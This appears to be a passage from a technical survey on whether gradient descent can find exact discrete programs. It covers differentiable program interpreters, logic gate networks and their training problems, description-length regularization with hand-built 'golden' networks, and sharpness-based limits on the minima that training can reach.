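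### Choosing operators and tuning constants

The TerpreT comparison is ten years old, but a recent one gives the same ranking. Sheneman (2026), in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, built an interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language, through which gradients can flow. One experiment asked for a formula of the form a · op₁(x, op₂(x)), with both operations chosen from a list of eight. There are only 64 combinations, plus the constant a. Sheneman tried each method 20 times on each of 12 formulas:

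| Method | Correct operations | Average time per try |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all 64 combinations | 100% | 0.012 seconds |
| Evolutionary search | 82.9% | 0.57 seconds |
| Gradient descent with Gumbel-Softmax | 10.8% | 689 seconds |
| One random guess | 2.1% | not given |

The evolutionary search kept a population of 32 formulas, and combined and altered the best ones for 100 generations. Gradient descent had an advantage because its loss also used the slopes of the target formula, but eleven minutes of it did only about as well as five random guesses. A space of 64 candidates is a poor test of gradient descent, since it is small enough to search exhaustively. Sheneman leaves open whether gradients would do better where exhaustive search is impossible.

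When the unknowns are continuous, gradient methods instead outperform gradient-free search. Sheneman wrote a model of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, as a fixed Scheme program with between 58 and 611 adjustable numbers. Two gradient methods fitted the model to real temperature records at every size, while differential evolution, a gradient-free method that recombines a population of candidates, failed at every size. So the difficulty for gradient descent comes from choosing the program's structure, not from running the program.

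This suggests using another method to find the program's structure and gradient descent to tune its numerical values. *Synthesized Differentiable Programs* describes a system that finds a program by discrete search, compiles it into the weights of a neural network, and tunes those weights by gradient descent. Sheneman had a language model propose the structure and used gradients to fit the constants.

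Even systems built to search over program structure may use much of their search to tune constants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. On mathematical tasks, the study took programs from partway through a run, froze their structure, and tuned only their constants with 24 trials of an automatic optimizer. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run.

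Like gradient descent, evolutionary search needs partial progress to show up in the score. Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, studied a task that meets this condition. The goal is to build the largest possible number from a constant using a limited depth of additions and multiplications, and better expressions score higher all the way to the best one. They proved that a simple evolutionary method solves the task in O(log⁹ n) time, where n is the size of the best expression written as a tree.

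Earlier methods that evolve trees take longer than n. The faster method stores programs as graphs, in which several later steps can reuse one result. At depth 10, the best tree has 2,047 nodes, but a graph needs only about one node per level. The form of the program therefore matters a great deal to evolutionary search, as it does to gradient descent. Dang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that simple tree-based evolution can efficiently learn the AND of n bits but not their XOR, or parity, for which a partly correct answer again earns no credit.

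### A language that training designs for itself

The relaxed programs so far used operations that people had chosen, but Macfarlane and colleagues' Neural Language Interpreter learns its own. It has a vocabulary of tokens with no initial meaning. One network takes a few input-output examples and outputs a sequence of tokens, and another executes the sequence one token at a time. During training, Gumbel-Softmax makes the choice of tokens continuous so that gradient descent can train both networks together.

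On one task, the system learned to shift a list by one to five places, using one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two. Macfarlane and colleagues then tested it on shifts of six to ten places. The programs it proposed were never right, but accuracy rose to 99% when gradient descent adjusted the proposal to fit the new examples, starting from several nearby points. With the same adjustment, accuracy reached 100% when the system trained on long shifts and was tested on short ones, and 91% on combinations of operations that appeared only separately in training.

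This is much better than the results with fixed languages, and several differences in the setting could explain it. Descent starts from an informed guess rather than a random point, and training has already shaped the language to work under relaxation. The programs are also short and have no branches. Discreteness still mattered, since accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% when the researchers removed it from either the programs or their execution. However, the system runs the final soft program without rounding it, so these scores don't show that descent found a program that would still work after rounding.

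### Correct answers without the original rules

Logical rules give a clean example of the gap between representing a program and finding it. A *definite Horn program* is a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". Starting from some known facts, a computer applies the rules until nothing new follows. Mejri (2026), in *Differentiable Horn Programs*, built a continuous version in which every fact has a value between 0 and 1. A rule with k conditions fires with strength

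σ(10 · (Σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> − k + ½))

where s<sub>i</sub> is the value of fact i, the weight u<sub>i</sub> is close to 1 for the rule's conditions and close to 0 for other facts, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a rule with two conditions, the strength is about 0.993 if both hold and 0.007 if only one does.

Mejri proved that every such program has explicit weights that reproduce its conclusions exactly, as long as the network does not run for too many steps, because small leaks from rules that should not fire eventually add up. With these weights, the network made no mistakes in 2,000 tests on four rule sets, the largest with 648 rules about 504 facts.

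Gradient descent ends up far from those weights, probably not because they are fragile. The logits behind the u<sub>i</sub> are +10 or −10, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to them left accuracy at 100%. Yet Mejri reports that the trained networks' accuracy on inputs unlike the training data "can be substantial". The paper gives no figures for this, so the claim is hard to judge. Distance between weights is also a weak test of whether two networks run the same program, since renumbering the rules changes the weights a lot but doesn't change any answer.

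Mejri suggests that training spreads the rules across many weights instead of storing one rule in each row. If so, rounding the network's rows, the last step of the recipe, would not recover the rules even when the earlier steps had produced a network that gives the right answers.

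## How do differentiable logic gate networks learn circuits?

Gradient descent almost never found the five-gate adder in the TerpreT experiments, but in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues used it to train circuits with millions of gates to recognize images. The trained networks are ordinary digital circuits, so they run fast. One classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

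### The method

A *logic gate network* arranges gates in layers. Each gate reads two bits and outputs one. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR, two constants, and *pass-through* gates, which copy one of their inputs. The method chooses among them as follows:

1. Turn the input into bits, for example by checking whether each color value in an image is above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
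2. Connect each gate to two randomly chosen outputs of the layer below. These connections never change.
3. Give each gate 16 adjustable numbers, one per function, and convert them into probabilities p<sub>i</sub> with a softmax.
4. Replace each function with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each formula gives the probability of a 1 if the inputs are independent and equal 1 with probabilities a and b. The gate outputs the mixture Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>(a, b).
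5. Divide the last layer's gates into one group per class, and add up each group's outputs to get a score for that class. Train the probabilities by gradient descent so that the correct class scores highest.
6. Keep only the most probable function for each gate.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a circuit of 384,000 gates classified 98.47% of the test images correctly after rounding. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, the largest circuit had 5.12 million gates and reached 62.14%. The best ordinary fully connected network in the comparison reached 74.3%, using 31.6 million weights and much finer color information.

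In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 12 layers of 256,000 gates each, which allow about 10<sup>3,699,056</sup> combinations of gate functions. The TerpreT adder had far fewer combinations, yet gradient descent did much worse on it, so the size of the search space cannot explain the difference.

The way these networks vote on an answer probably explains much of the difference. If 1,000 final gates vote on ten classes, each class has 100 votes. A gate that votes correctly slightly more often than chance usually lowers the loss by itself, so training can improve the circuit one small part at a time. In the adder, by contrast, most of the gates had to be right before the outputs were correct.

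### Why early layers get so little gradient

Suppose every gate starts with equal weight on all 16 functions. For each function f, the list also contains its opposite, 1 − f, and the two average ½. Each gate therefore outputs ½ for every input, and its slope is zero with respect to both a and b. Training multiplies these slopes to compute the gradients for earlier layers, so no gradient passes back through any gate.

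The gate's own 16 numbers get a gradient proportional to (f<sub>i</sub>(a, b) − ½)/16. But above the first layer, a and b would be ½ for every image, so these numbers could only adjust a constant. By symmetry, the slopes would also stay at zero throughout training, so a network with two or more layers would never learn anything about the images.

Some functions also block the gradient when their inputs are ½. At a = b = ½, AND and OR have a slope of ½ in each input, but the slope of XOR in a is 1 − 2b = 0. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, changing a does not affect the chance that the two inputs differ. Once b is 0 or 1, the slope is 1 or −1, so the gradient is no longer blocked. In a trained four-layer network for CIFAR-10, XOR and its negation were the most common gates in the last layer.

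Real training starts from random numbers, so the cancellation is only partial. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, wrote the slope of a gate as a sum over the eight pairs of opposites:

∂(output)/∂a = Σ<sub>i=1…8</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>¬i</sub>) · ∂f<sub>i</sub>/∂a

Here p<sub>¬i</sub> is the probability of the opposite of function i. Each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum tends to be small. Rüttgers and colleagues found that the gradient shrank to about 10<sup>−34</sup> of its size over 40 layers, an average factor of about 0.14 per layer. Petersen and colleagues trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. This rescaling can compensate for small gradients, but not for ones too small for the computer to represent accurately.

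A different start solves most of this problem. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) began with about 90% of each gate's probability on the function that copies input a. They did this by setting that function's number to 5 and the other 15 to 0. The slope in a is then

(e<sup>5</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>5</sup> + 15) ≈ 0.90

After 40 layers, about 1.6% of the gradient would remain. The network starts as a set of wires, and training replaces some of them with real operations.

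A *convolutional* logic gate network applies the same small trees of gates at every position in an image. With 15 trainable layers, one such network reached 84.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the pass-through start and 76.18% from the usual random start. The largest version, with 61 million gates, reached 86.29%.

The pass-through start weakens the gradient for the other 15 functions. Each begins with a probability of about 0.6%, compared with 6.25% in an equal mixture. Because the gradient for a function's number is proportional to its probability, each begins with about a tenth of the gradient it would get from an equal mixture. Rüttgers and colleagues describe this as a tension between keeping the gradient from vanishing and letting gates change.

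Vanishing gradients are an optimization failure, but the choice of relaxation makes them worse. Rüttgers and colleagues replaced the 16 probabilities with four numbers between 0 and 1, one for the gate's output on each combination of input bits. This removes the paired opposites, but the gradient still shrank to about 10<sup>−16</sup> over 40 layers from an ordinary random start. The new parametrization worked well only with a pass-through start.

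### From mixtures to circuits

Rounding is harmless if every gate has settled on one function. In the 2022 experiments most gates settled, and the discretization gap on MNIST was below 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, Yousefi and colleagues found that rounding could reduce accuracy by about 3%, and that the gap grew with depth. In their 12-layer network, 49.81% of the gates were about as far from settling on one function after training as before it.

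Their remedy combines Gumbel noise with a straight-through estimator, so the network runs as a discrete circuit from the start of training. On CIFAR-10, it reached the plain method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster, reduced the gap by 98%, and left no gates undecided by the same measure. The plain network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ended, so some of this advantage may come from the time limit.

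Yousefi and colleagues explain the benefit of the noise through the curvature of the loss. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

L + (π²/12τ²) · tr(H)

where τ is the temperature and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Training on this average penalizes sharp solutions, for which the jump to a single function would do more damage. The formula is least reliable at low temperatures, because the terms it leaves out grow like 1/τ³. Training was fastest at τ = 0.25, where those terms may not be small. The measurements do agree with its direction, since lower temperatures gave lower estimated total curvature. An experiment without the straight-through estimator also showed that noise alone reduced the gap, and the estimator reduced it further but slightly slowed training.

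The 16-way mixture has another flaw, which Rüttgers and colleagues illustrate with a single gate. Suppose it has probability 0.4 on copying a, 0.3 on copying b and 0.3 on OR:

| Inputs (a, b) | Mixture | Copy a | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most probable function is "copy a", but the mixture behaves most like OR. With four numbers per gate, rounding each output to the nearest bit gives OR. The relaxation causes this mismatch, because many different mixtures of the 16 functions produce the same outputs. On CIFAR-100, the four-number version of an 80-layer network matched the original's best accuracy in 8.5 times fewer steps.

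Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, also use four numbers, but as the weights of parities. With the input bits written as u and v, each ±1, the gate computes

σ((θ₁ + θ₂u + θ₃v + θ₄uv)/τ)

where σ is the sigmoid. XOR needs only the last term, while AND uses all four. This is the same expansion into parities that defines a staircase function, applied to each gate.

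It also makes larger gates practical. A six-input gate needs 64 numbers, whereas a mixture over every possible function would need 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. On CIFAR-10, networks built from two-, four- and six-input gates reached similar accuracy, though it was somewhat lower with six inputs. In a small convolutional network, four-input gates gave slightly better final accuracy than trees of two-input gates but learned more slowly. Gerlach and colleagues attribute this to a larger discretization gap, which has so far kept the design from working in deeper convolutional networks.

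### The most probable circuit may not be the best

Even a network of nearly certain gates can round to a bad circuit. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves this with an example. The example has 1,000 gates, each with a 99% probability of always outputting 0 and a 1% probability of always outputting 1, and the correct sum of their outputs is 10. In the relaxed network, each gate outputs its average, 0.01, so the sum is exactly 10. Rounding turns every gate into a constant 0, so the sum drops to 0, even though a circuit with exactly ten constant 1s would give the correct answer. With a million gates, each would be 99.999% certain, and the error after rounding would be the same.

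In this example, the whole error shows up as an ordinary discretization gap, so comparing accuracy before and after rounding would reveal it. Closing the gap is still not enough to guarantee the best circuit. Write R for the expected loss. Gerlach splits the shortfall of the rounded circuit into three parts:

R(rounded) − R(best circuit) = [R(trained) − R(best mixture)] + [R(best mixture) − R(best circuit)] + [R(rounded) − R(trained)]

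The last bracket is the discretization gap. If it is zero, the shortfall is the difference between the trained network and the best circuit, which can still be large. For example, training might settle firmly on the wrong gates, in which case rounding would change nothing and the circuit would still be wrong.

Gerlach also tried to choose each gate's function by its effect on the loss. For each gate, the gradient gives a quick estimate of how the loss would change if the gate switched to any of the 16 functions. Choosing the function with the lowest estimated loss often increased the actual loss, because that function tended to change the gate's output a lot and the estimate holds only for small changes. The estimate was much more accurate for the most probable function, which usually changed the output very little.

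Letting the network adapt to discrete gates before training ended helped more. In one convolutional network, switching every gate to its most probable function after 400,000 of 600,000 steps gave 66.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.63% when the gates were rounded only at the end. A more careful schedule, which fixed gates individually when the estimate was favorable, did no better, at 66.25%.

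### Depth and wiring

Better optimization does not by itself make deeper circuits more accurate. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, trained randomly wired networks with both a pass-through start and a straight-through estimator. The weight updates stayed large in nearly every layer, and there was no discretization gap because the network already ran as a discrete circuit during training. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they added layers of 12,000 gates:

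| Layers | Random wiring | Wiring with direct access to the image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.56% | 53.59% |
| 10 | 50.51% | 54.25% |
| 50 | 50.16% | 56.12% |
| 100 | 48.73% | 56.41% |
| 150 | 47.91% | 56.50% |

With random wiring, an early gate in a deep network affects almost every final gate. Before any training, An and colleagues separated each early gate's gradient into the contributions from each final gate. In a 100-layer network, many early gates received no usable contribution. Wiring each class separately restored the contributions, but they partly canceled because they pushed the same gate in different directions.

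In the new design, each gate takes one input from the gate directly below it and the other from the original image, so each final gate has its own separate chain. Training also selects each image bit from 32 random candidates. Accuracy generally improved with depth even without the pass-through start or the straight-through estimator, though it was lower overall than with them. This is good evidence that random wiring causes a separate failure.

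The chains use little of their depth. In a trained 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates after the first layer passed their state upward unchanged and 11.4% combined it with an image bit, so each chain performed about 11 real operations on average. The chains also cannot share intermediate results, and such sharing is one of the main ways that deep circuits save gates. The design makes additional layers useful, but it does not show that gradient descent can exploit everything a deep circuit could do.

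The two groups got conflicting results with the four-number parametrization. Rüttgers and colleagues found that it kept its accuracy as networks became deeper, although the benefits of depth eventually faded. In An and colleagues' reimplementation, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.22% with 4 layers to 22.72% with 150. They did not randomly crop and flip the training images as in the original experiments, so the comparison is not exact.

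Wiring may also limit how well a circuit uses its inputs. When Rüttgers and colleagues used more bits for each color value, an ordinary convolutional network improved but a convolutional logic network did not. They suspect that random connections rarely bring related bits together. Petersen and colleagues found in 2024 that their convolutional network was more accurate when each tree read from two channels of the layer below (84.99%) than when it read from eight (83.53%), because using fewer channels made comparisons within a channel more likely.

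One response is to train the connections too. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a variant by Yue and Jha that learns the connections, the gates and the thresholds that turn inputs into bits. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) is a more recent example. But training the connections does not always improve accuracy. In experiments by An and colleagues, training also selected which gate below each gate reads, from up to 32 candidates. This raised accuracy slightly with 4 layers, from 53.59% to at most 54.11%, but lowered it with 50 layers, from 56.12% to 55.11%.

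Making a network wider can also stop improving its accuracy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, varied the number of gate trees in each layer of a convolutional network. They measured the difference between two trees by comparing the gates at matching positions and counting the input pairs on which their outputs differed. As the first layer grew from 128 trees to 512, the average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86 and accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveled off. Many of the added trees nearly duplicated existing ones, so they added little.

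Accuracy improved when Park and colleagues divided the trees into groups and added a small logic circuit that selects one group for each image. The average difference rose to 4.89 at the largest size. The gates were the same and only their organization changed, so the plateau seems to come from training, which does too little to make the extra trees differ, and probably not from a limit on what such gates can express.

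Nearly all of these figures come from images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, so they don't show how the methods would perform on full-size photographs. In 2025, Yousefi and colleagues still listed ImageNet32, the large ImageNet collection shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, as a future test.

### Useful circuits and exact ones

The MONK problems, three small classification tasks from the early 1990s, test the learning of exact rules better than photographs do. In the second problem, each example has six attributes, and the answer is yes if exactly two of them take their first value. A few dozen gates, wired correctly, could compute this rule. Petersen and colleagues' 72-gate network averaged 90.9% accuracy in 2022, compared with 100% for an ordinary neural network with 162 weights and about 70% for decision trees. The logic network's random wiring may have made the exact rule impossible to represent,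 so the result does not show whether the wiring or the training caused the errors.

Exact rules are easier to check when every possible input can appear in training. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbors, which gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 cases. Yousefi and colleagues cite work that uses logic gate networks to recover the rules of such *cellular automata* from observations. A circuit that gives the right answer in all 512 cases implements the exact rule, even if it contains unnecessary gates. High accuracy on photographs doesn't guarantee that a circuit is right for every input, because the test images are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

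The trained circuits are also far from minimal. The loss rewards correct classifications, not small circuits, and the results include long runs of pass-through gates and many near-copies of the same tree. Hardware designers can replace the pass-through gates with wires afterwards. The extra gates may be part of why training works. TerpreT's circuits were also easier to find when they had spare gates, and an image classifier has many adequate solutions in which no particular gate is essential. The success of logic gate networks is therefore strong evidence that gradient descent can find large, useful discrete circuits, but weak evidence that it can find the smallest circuit for a task or one that is correct on every input.

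## When does training move away from an exact solution?

People can write down exact networks for many tasks that training fails to solve, as the hand-set adders on AdderBoard show. Using gradient descent to refine those weights can move them away from the exact solution. Some other network may have a lower loss, or the steps may be too large for the weights to stay in a narrow minimum.

### Golden networks

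In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One of them, Dyck-1, contains every well-matched string of brackets, such as (()). After each symbol, a recurrent network gives a probability for every possible next symbol. The strings are random, so no network can predict every symbol, but a perfect network, which Abudy and colleagues call *golden*, matches the true probabilities throughout. They had a golden network for each of six languages. Some of these networks were built by hand and others came from earlier searches.

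They then started training from a golden network and added one of several penalties to the loss. Engineers use such penalties to discourage *overfitting*, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. The *L1* penalty, α·Σ|w|, and the *L2* penalty, α·Σw², both favor small weights. Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all the weights.

The alternative that Abudy and colleagues recommend is *minimum description length*, which means minimizing

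|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data using the network's predictions. Encoding a symbol to which the network gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so |D:H| is the usual cross-entropy loss. Memorizing the training strings lowers |D:H| but increases |H|.

To compute |H|, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) encodes each weight as a fraction. One bit records the sign. The numerator and denominator follow in binary, each preceded by as many ones as it has binary digits and then a zero. The weight 2/5, for example, takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

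This measure can differ sharply from L2. The weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57 bits but adds only about 0.0005 to Σw². A weight of 127 takes 19 bits and adds 16,129. Small weights can therefore hold a lot of information in their later digits, and in principle a single weight could store an entire text. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient methods would probably not find such a weight. It is more plausible that the digits of many weights would encode quirks of the sample.

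The length |H| jumps whenever a fraction changes, so it has no useful gradient. Abudy and colleagues minimized it with a genetic search, which randomly alters networks and keeps those with better scores. They ran the same search with the other penalties for comparison. For Dyck-1, these are the percentages by which the final network's test loss exceeded the best possible value:

| Objective | Genetic search over whole networks | Genetic search over weights only | Gradient descent |
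|---|---|---|---|
| Golden network at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Description length | 0.1% | 0.1% | not applicable |
| L1 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| L2 | 10.7% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| No penalty | 15.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Gradient descent needed a different golden network, built only from smooth functions, which was already slightly off at the start.

The first column shows overfitting. Under L2, the winning network's description grew from 113 bits to 1,140. Its loss on the training strings was 4.2% below the value for the true grammar, which is possible only by fitting chance patterns in the sample. It also gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur, so its true test loss is infinite. The 10.7% figure comes from replacing those zeros with 10<sup>−10</sup>.

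Even when training could change only the weights, the test loss on a small fragment of English ended 39.3% above the optimum under L2 regularization and 0.8% above it under description length.

These results favor description length, but the golden network for Dyck-1 was bound to do well by that measure because it came from an earlier search that minimized it. The Dyck-1 test strings also had at most ten symbols, so the test gives little evidence about long strings. The shortest network was not always perfect, either. For Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket, the search cut the golden network from 579 bits to 327, but the test loss rose by 2.0%.

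### Finite data, the penalty or the optimizer?

Abudy and colleagues blame the objective. That seems right, although the fault is different with and without a penalty.

Finite data can move training away from an exact solution. Suppose the grammar ends a string at some point with probability 0.3, and 31% of the training strings happen to end there. The training loss is then lowest for a network that outputs 0.31, so any competent optimizer will move toward that value. This raises the loss on new strings by only about 0.04% for that symbol. With unlimited data, the training frequency would match the grammar's probability, and the exact solution would be a minimum again.

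The gradient-descent runs fit this account. With no penalty, the Dyck-1 network's test loss rose only slightly, from 0.8% to 1.0% above the optimum. But the description of its weights grew from 148 bits to 4,876, because simple fractions became long decimals that computed almost the same thing.

The L1 and L2 runs are another matter. There the *training* loss also rose, to 1.1% and 1.2% above the optimum, so overfitting can't be the explanation. The penalty pulled the weights away from values that fitted the data better. Near a minimum w\*, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λ(w − w\*)², where λ is the curvature. Adding αw² moves the minimum to

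w = w\* · λ/(λ + 2α)

Under L2 with α = 1, a weight keeps 90% of its value if λ is 18, but only about 1% if λ is 0.02. L1 instead subtracts a fixed amount, α/λ, from the weight's size, and sets the weight to zero if that amount is larger than the weight. More data does not remove this shrinkage if the loss is an average over examples and α stays the same. A smaller α would have done less harm, but Abudy and colleagues report only α = 1 and a single random seed for gradient descent.

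Lan and colleagues had found an extreme case a year earlier. They set the weights of an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, so that it recognizes strings of n a's followed by n b's for any n. The network keeps a running count, and at every step a *forget gate* multiplies that count by a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 127 makes the number indistinguishable from 1. If the weight shrank to 5, the number would be 0.993, and after 100 steps about half the count would remain.

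The loss on short training strings barely changes as the weight falls from 127 to 20, so the curvature there is close to zero and even a weak L2 penalty moves the weight a long way. With α = 1, the lowest loss Lan and colleagues found near the golden LSTM was about 372,000, compared with 420 near the best network from their 3,360 training configurations. That trained network failed from n = 73 onward. Description length was lower near the golden network, at 3,920 bits, than near the trained one, at 5,880 bits.

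Lan and colleagues looked only at random two-dimensional slices through the space of weights, so they did not prove that the golden network is a local minimum under description length. It is more certain that the network is not a minimum under L2, because the slope of the expected loss is zero at an exact solution, while the slope of the penalty is zero only if every weight is zero.

Preferring rules with short descriptions also helps when data is limited. At most 2<sup>k</sup> rules have a description of k bits or fewer, so few short rules can fit many examples by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that if some k-bit rule gives the right answers, a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data needs on the order of k/ε examples to bring its error rate down to ε. For a 113-bit rule and a 1% error rate, that is around 11,000 examples,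 up to constants. This guarantee covers new examples of the same kind as the old ones, and it assumes that the learner can find the shortest rule.

That last assumption fails for gradient descent. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a description-length objective that does have gradients. It treats each weight as a spread of possible values, and weights are cheap to describe if they cluster around a few shared values. They tried it on transformers that compute the parity of a string of bits:

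| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks were perfect on the training strings. The new objective scores the exact solution better than what training found by a factor of about 3,000 in bits, yet gradient descent from a random start never came close to it. In a smaller test network that failed in the same way, Shaw and colleagues found that the shared values had merged into a single cluster, which they consider one possible cause. So a better objective may let an exact solution survive during training without making it reachable from a random start.

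### A step too large for the minimum

Step size also matters. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), a network that models an industrial plant started from weights that already reproduced the plant's best operating point. Training with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 distorted the model so that it no longer reproduced that point. A smaller learning rate reduced the drift, but the paper notes that this only protects an optimum that someone supplied.

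For plain gradient descent, the limit on the step size follows from one line of algebra. With the loss ½λ(w − w\*)², the gradient is λ(w − w\*), so one step of size η gives

w<sub>new</sub> − w\* = (1 − ηλ)(w − w\*)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 30, the factor 1 − ηλ is −2, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. An error of 0.001 becomes −0.002, then 0.004, and exceeds 1 after ten steps. With λ = 15, the factor is −0.5 and the error shrinks toward zero. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

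With many weights, the same rule holds separately along each principal direction of curvature, so the largest curvature, called the *sharpness*, determines whether gradient descent is stable at a minimum. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, gradient descent moves away from the minimum. Weights placed exactly on it would stay, because the gradient there is zero, but a rounding error is enough to dislodge them.

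Gradient descent can move away from one exact setting of the weights and still learn the same function through another. Suppose a network computes a·b·x and the right answer is x, with loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is exact, and the sharpness there is a² + b². At step size η = 0.1, the pair a = 5, b = 0.2 is unstable, with sharpness 25.04, while the pair a = b = 1 is stable, with sharpness 2. The step size rules out a function only if *every* setting of the weights that computes it is too sharp.

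### Functions that no stable weights compute

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained with the squared loss. The graph of such a network's output f against its input is made of connected straight segments. The integral of |f″| adds up the sizes of the changes in slope where the segments meet.

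If the network fits every training label exactly, its sharpness is at least

1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx

The weighting g(x) depends on the data and is largest near their center. A stable solution has sharpness of at most 2/η, so the integral, which measures total weighted bending, can be at most 1/η − ½. With η = 0.1, this limit is 9.5, however many neurons the network has.

When the labels are pure noise of typical size σ at n evenly spaced inputs, neighboring labels differ by about σ over a distance of about 1/n, so a line through all of them has slopes of about σn. Its slope must change by about that much at the majority of the points, for a total change of about σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a solution passing through all the labels can be stable only if the step size η is at most of order 1/n². Doubling the amount of data therefore cuts this limit by a factor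 of four. At ordinary step sizes, gradient descent on such a network cannot settle on a solution that fits the noise exactly.

If the loss isn't zero, the bound gains a term that grows with the loss, and the conclusion is similar. Away from the ends of the data, stable solutions approach the true function at nearly the best possible rate, with a squared error of about n<sup>−4/5</sup>. This assumes that training gets the loss below the noise level, which happened in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

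Large training steps create a simplicity bias by limiting a function's total change of slope. This limit excludes functions that bend a lot to fit noise, but Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it also excludes the correct function if that function bends a lot. Large steps may likewise exclude the transformers' parity solutions, whose sharpness grows with the length of the input.

### More inputs, less protection

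The protection weakens quickly as the number of inputs d grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to data spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. In this setting, the bending from a neuron that switches on at distance t from the center is weighted by about (1 − t)<sup>d+2</sup>. At t = 0.9, this weight is about 0.001 for one input and 10<sup>−12</sup> for ten.

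A neuron near the edge of the ball fires on very few examples. The loss is an average over all examples, so such a neuron adds little to the loss's curvature even if its weights are large. A high-dimensional ball has room for a huge number of these neurons, pointing in different directions, and together they can memorize noise while the minimum stays flat. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering*.

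One experiment trained a network on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with added noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no penalty, each neuron ended up firing on at most about 10% of the examples. The network's squared error against the true function was about 1.105, so it had fit essentially all the noise. With a small step size and an L2 penalty, the error was 0.055.

L2 therefore rescued the linear solution here, which needs only small weights, although it destroyed the golden LSTM, whose counter needs enormous ones. Whether the penalty helps depends on how large the correct solution's weights are.

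The theory gives a similar ranking. With ten input variables and n training examples, the worst-case gap between training and test error shrinks no faster than n<sup>−2/11</sup> if flatness is the only constraint, so halving the gap takes at least about 45 times as much data. For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks at a rate of n<sup>−1/4</sup>, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

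Real data rarely fill a ball evenly, and their shape matters more than the number of inputs. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) first considers the worst case, in which all the inputs lie on a sphere and a flat cut can separate any single point from the rest. It proves that a network with at most n hidden neurons can then fit any n labels of size up to D with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 labels of size 1, this bound is 1.003, so the fit is stable at any step size below about 1.99, and the step size does not prevent the network from memorizing the labels.

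If the data lie on a few low-dimensional pieces, such as lines or planes, the guarantee depends on the dimension of the pieces instead of the number of inputs. In an experiment with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02 against the true function. A network trained the same way on points from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Training on images of handwritten digits was more like training on the lines. Networks fitted random Gaussian inputs quickly, but needed orders of magnitude more steps to overfit the digits even mildly. All of these theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, so it is still unknown how far they apply to deep networks.

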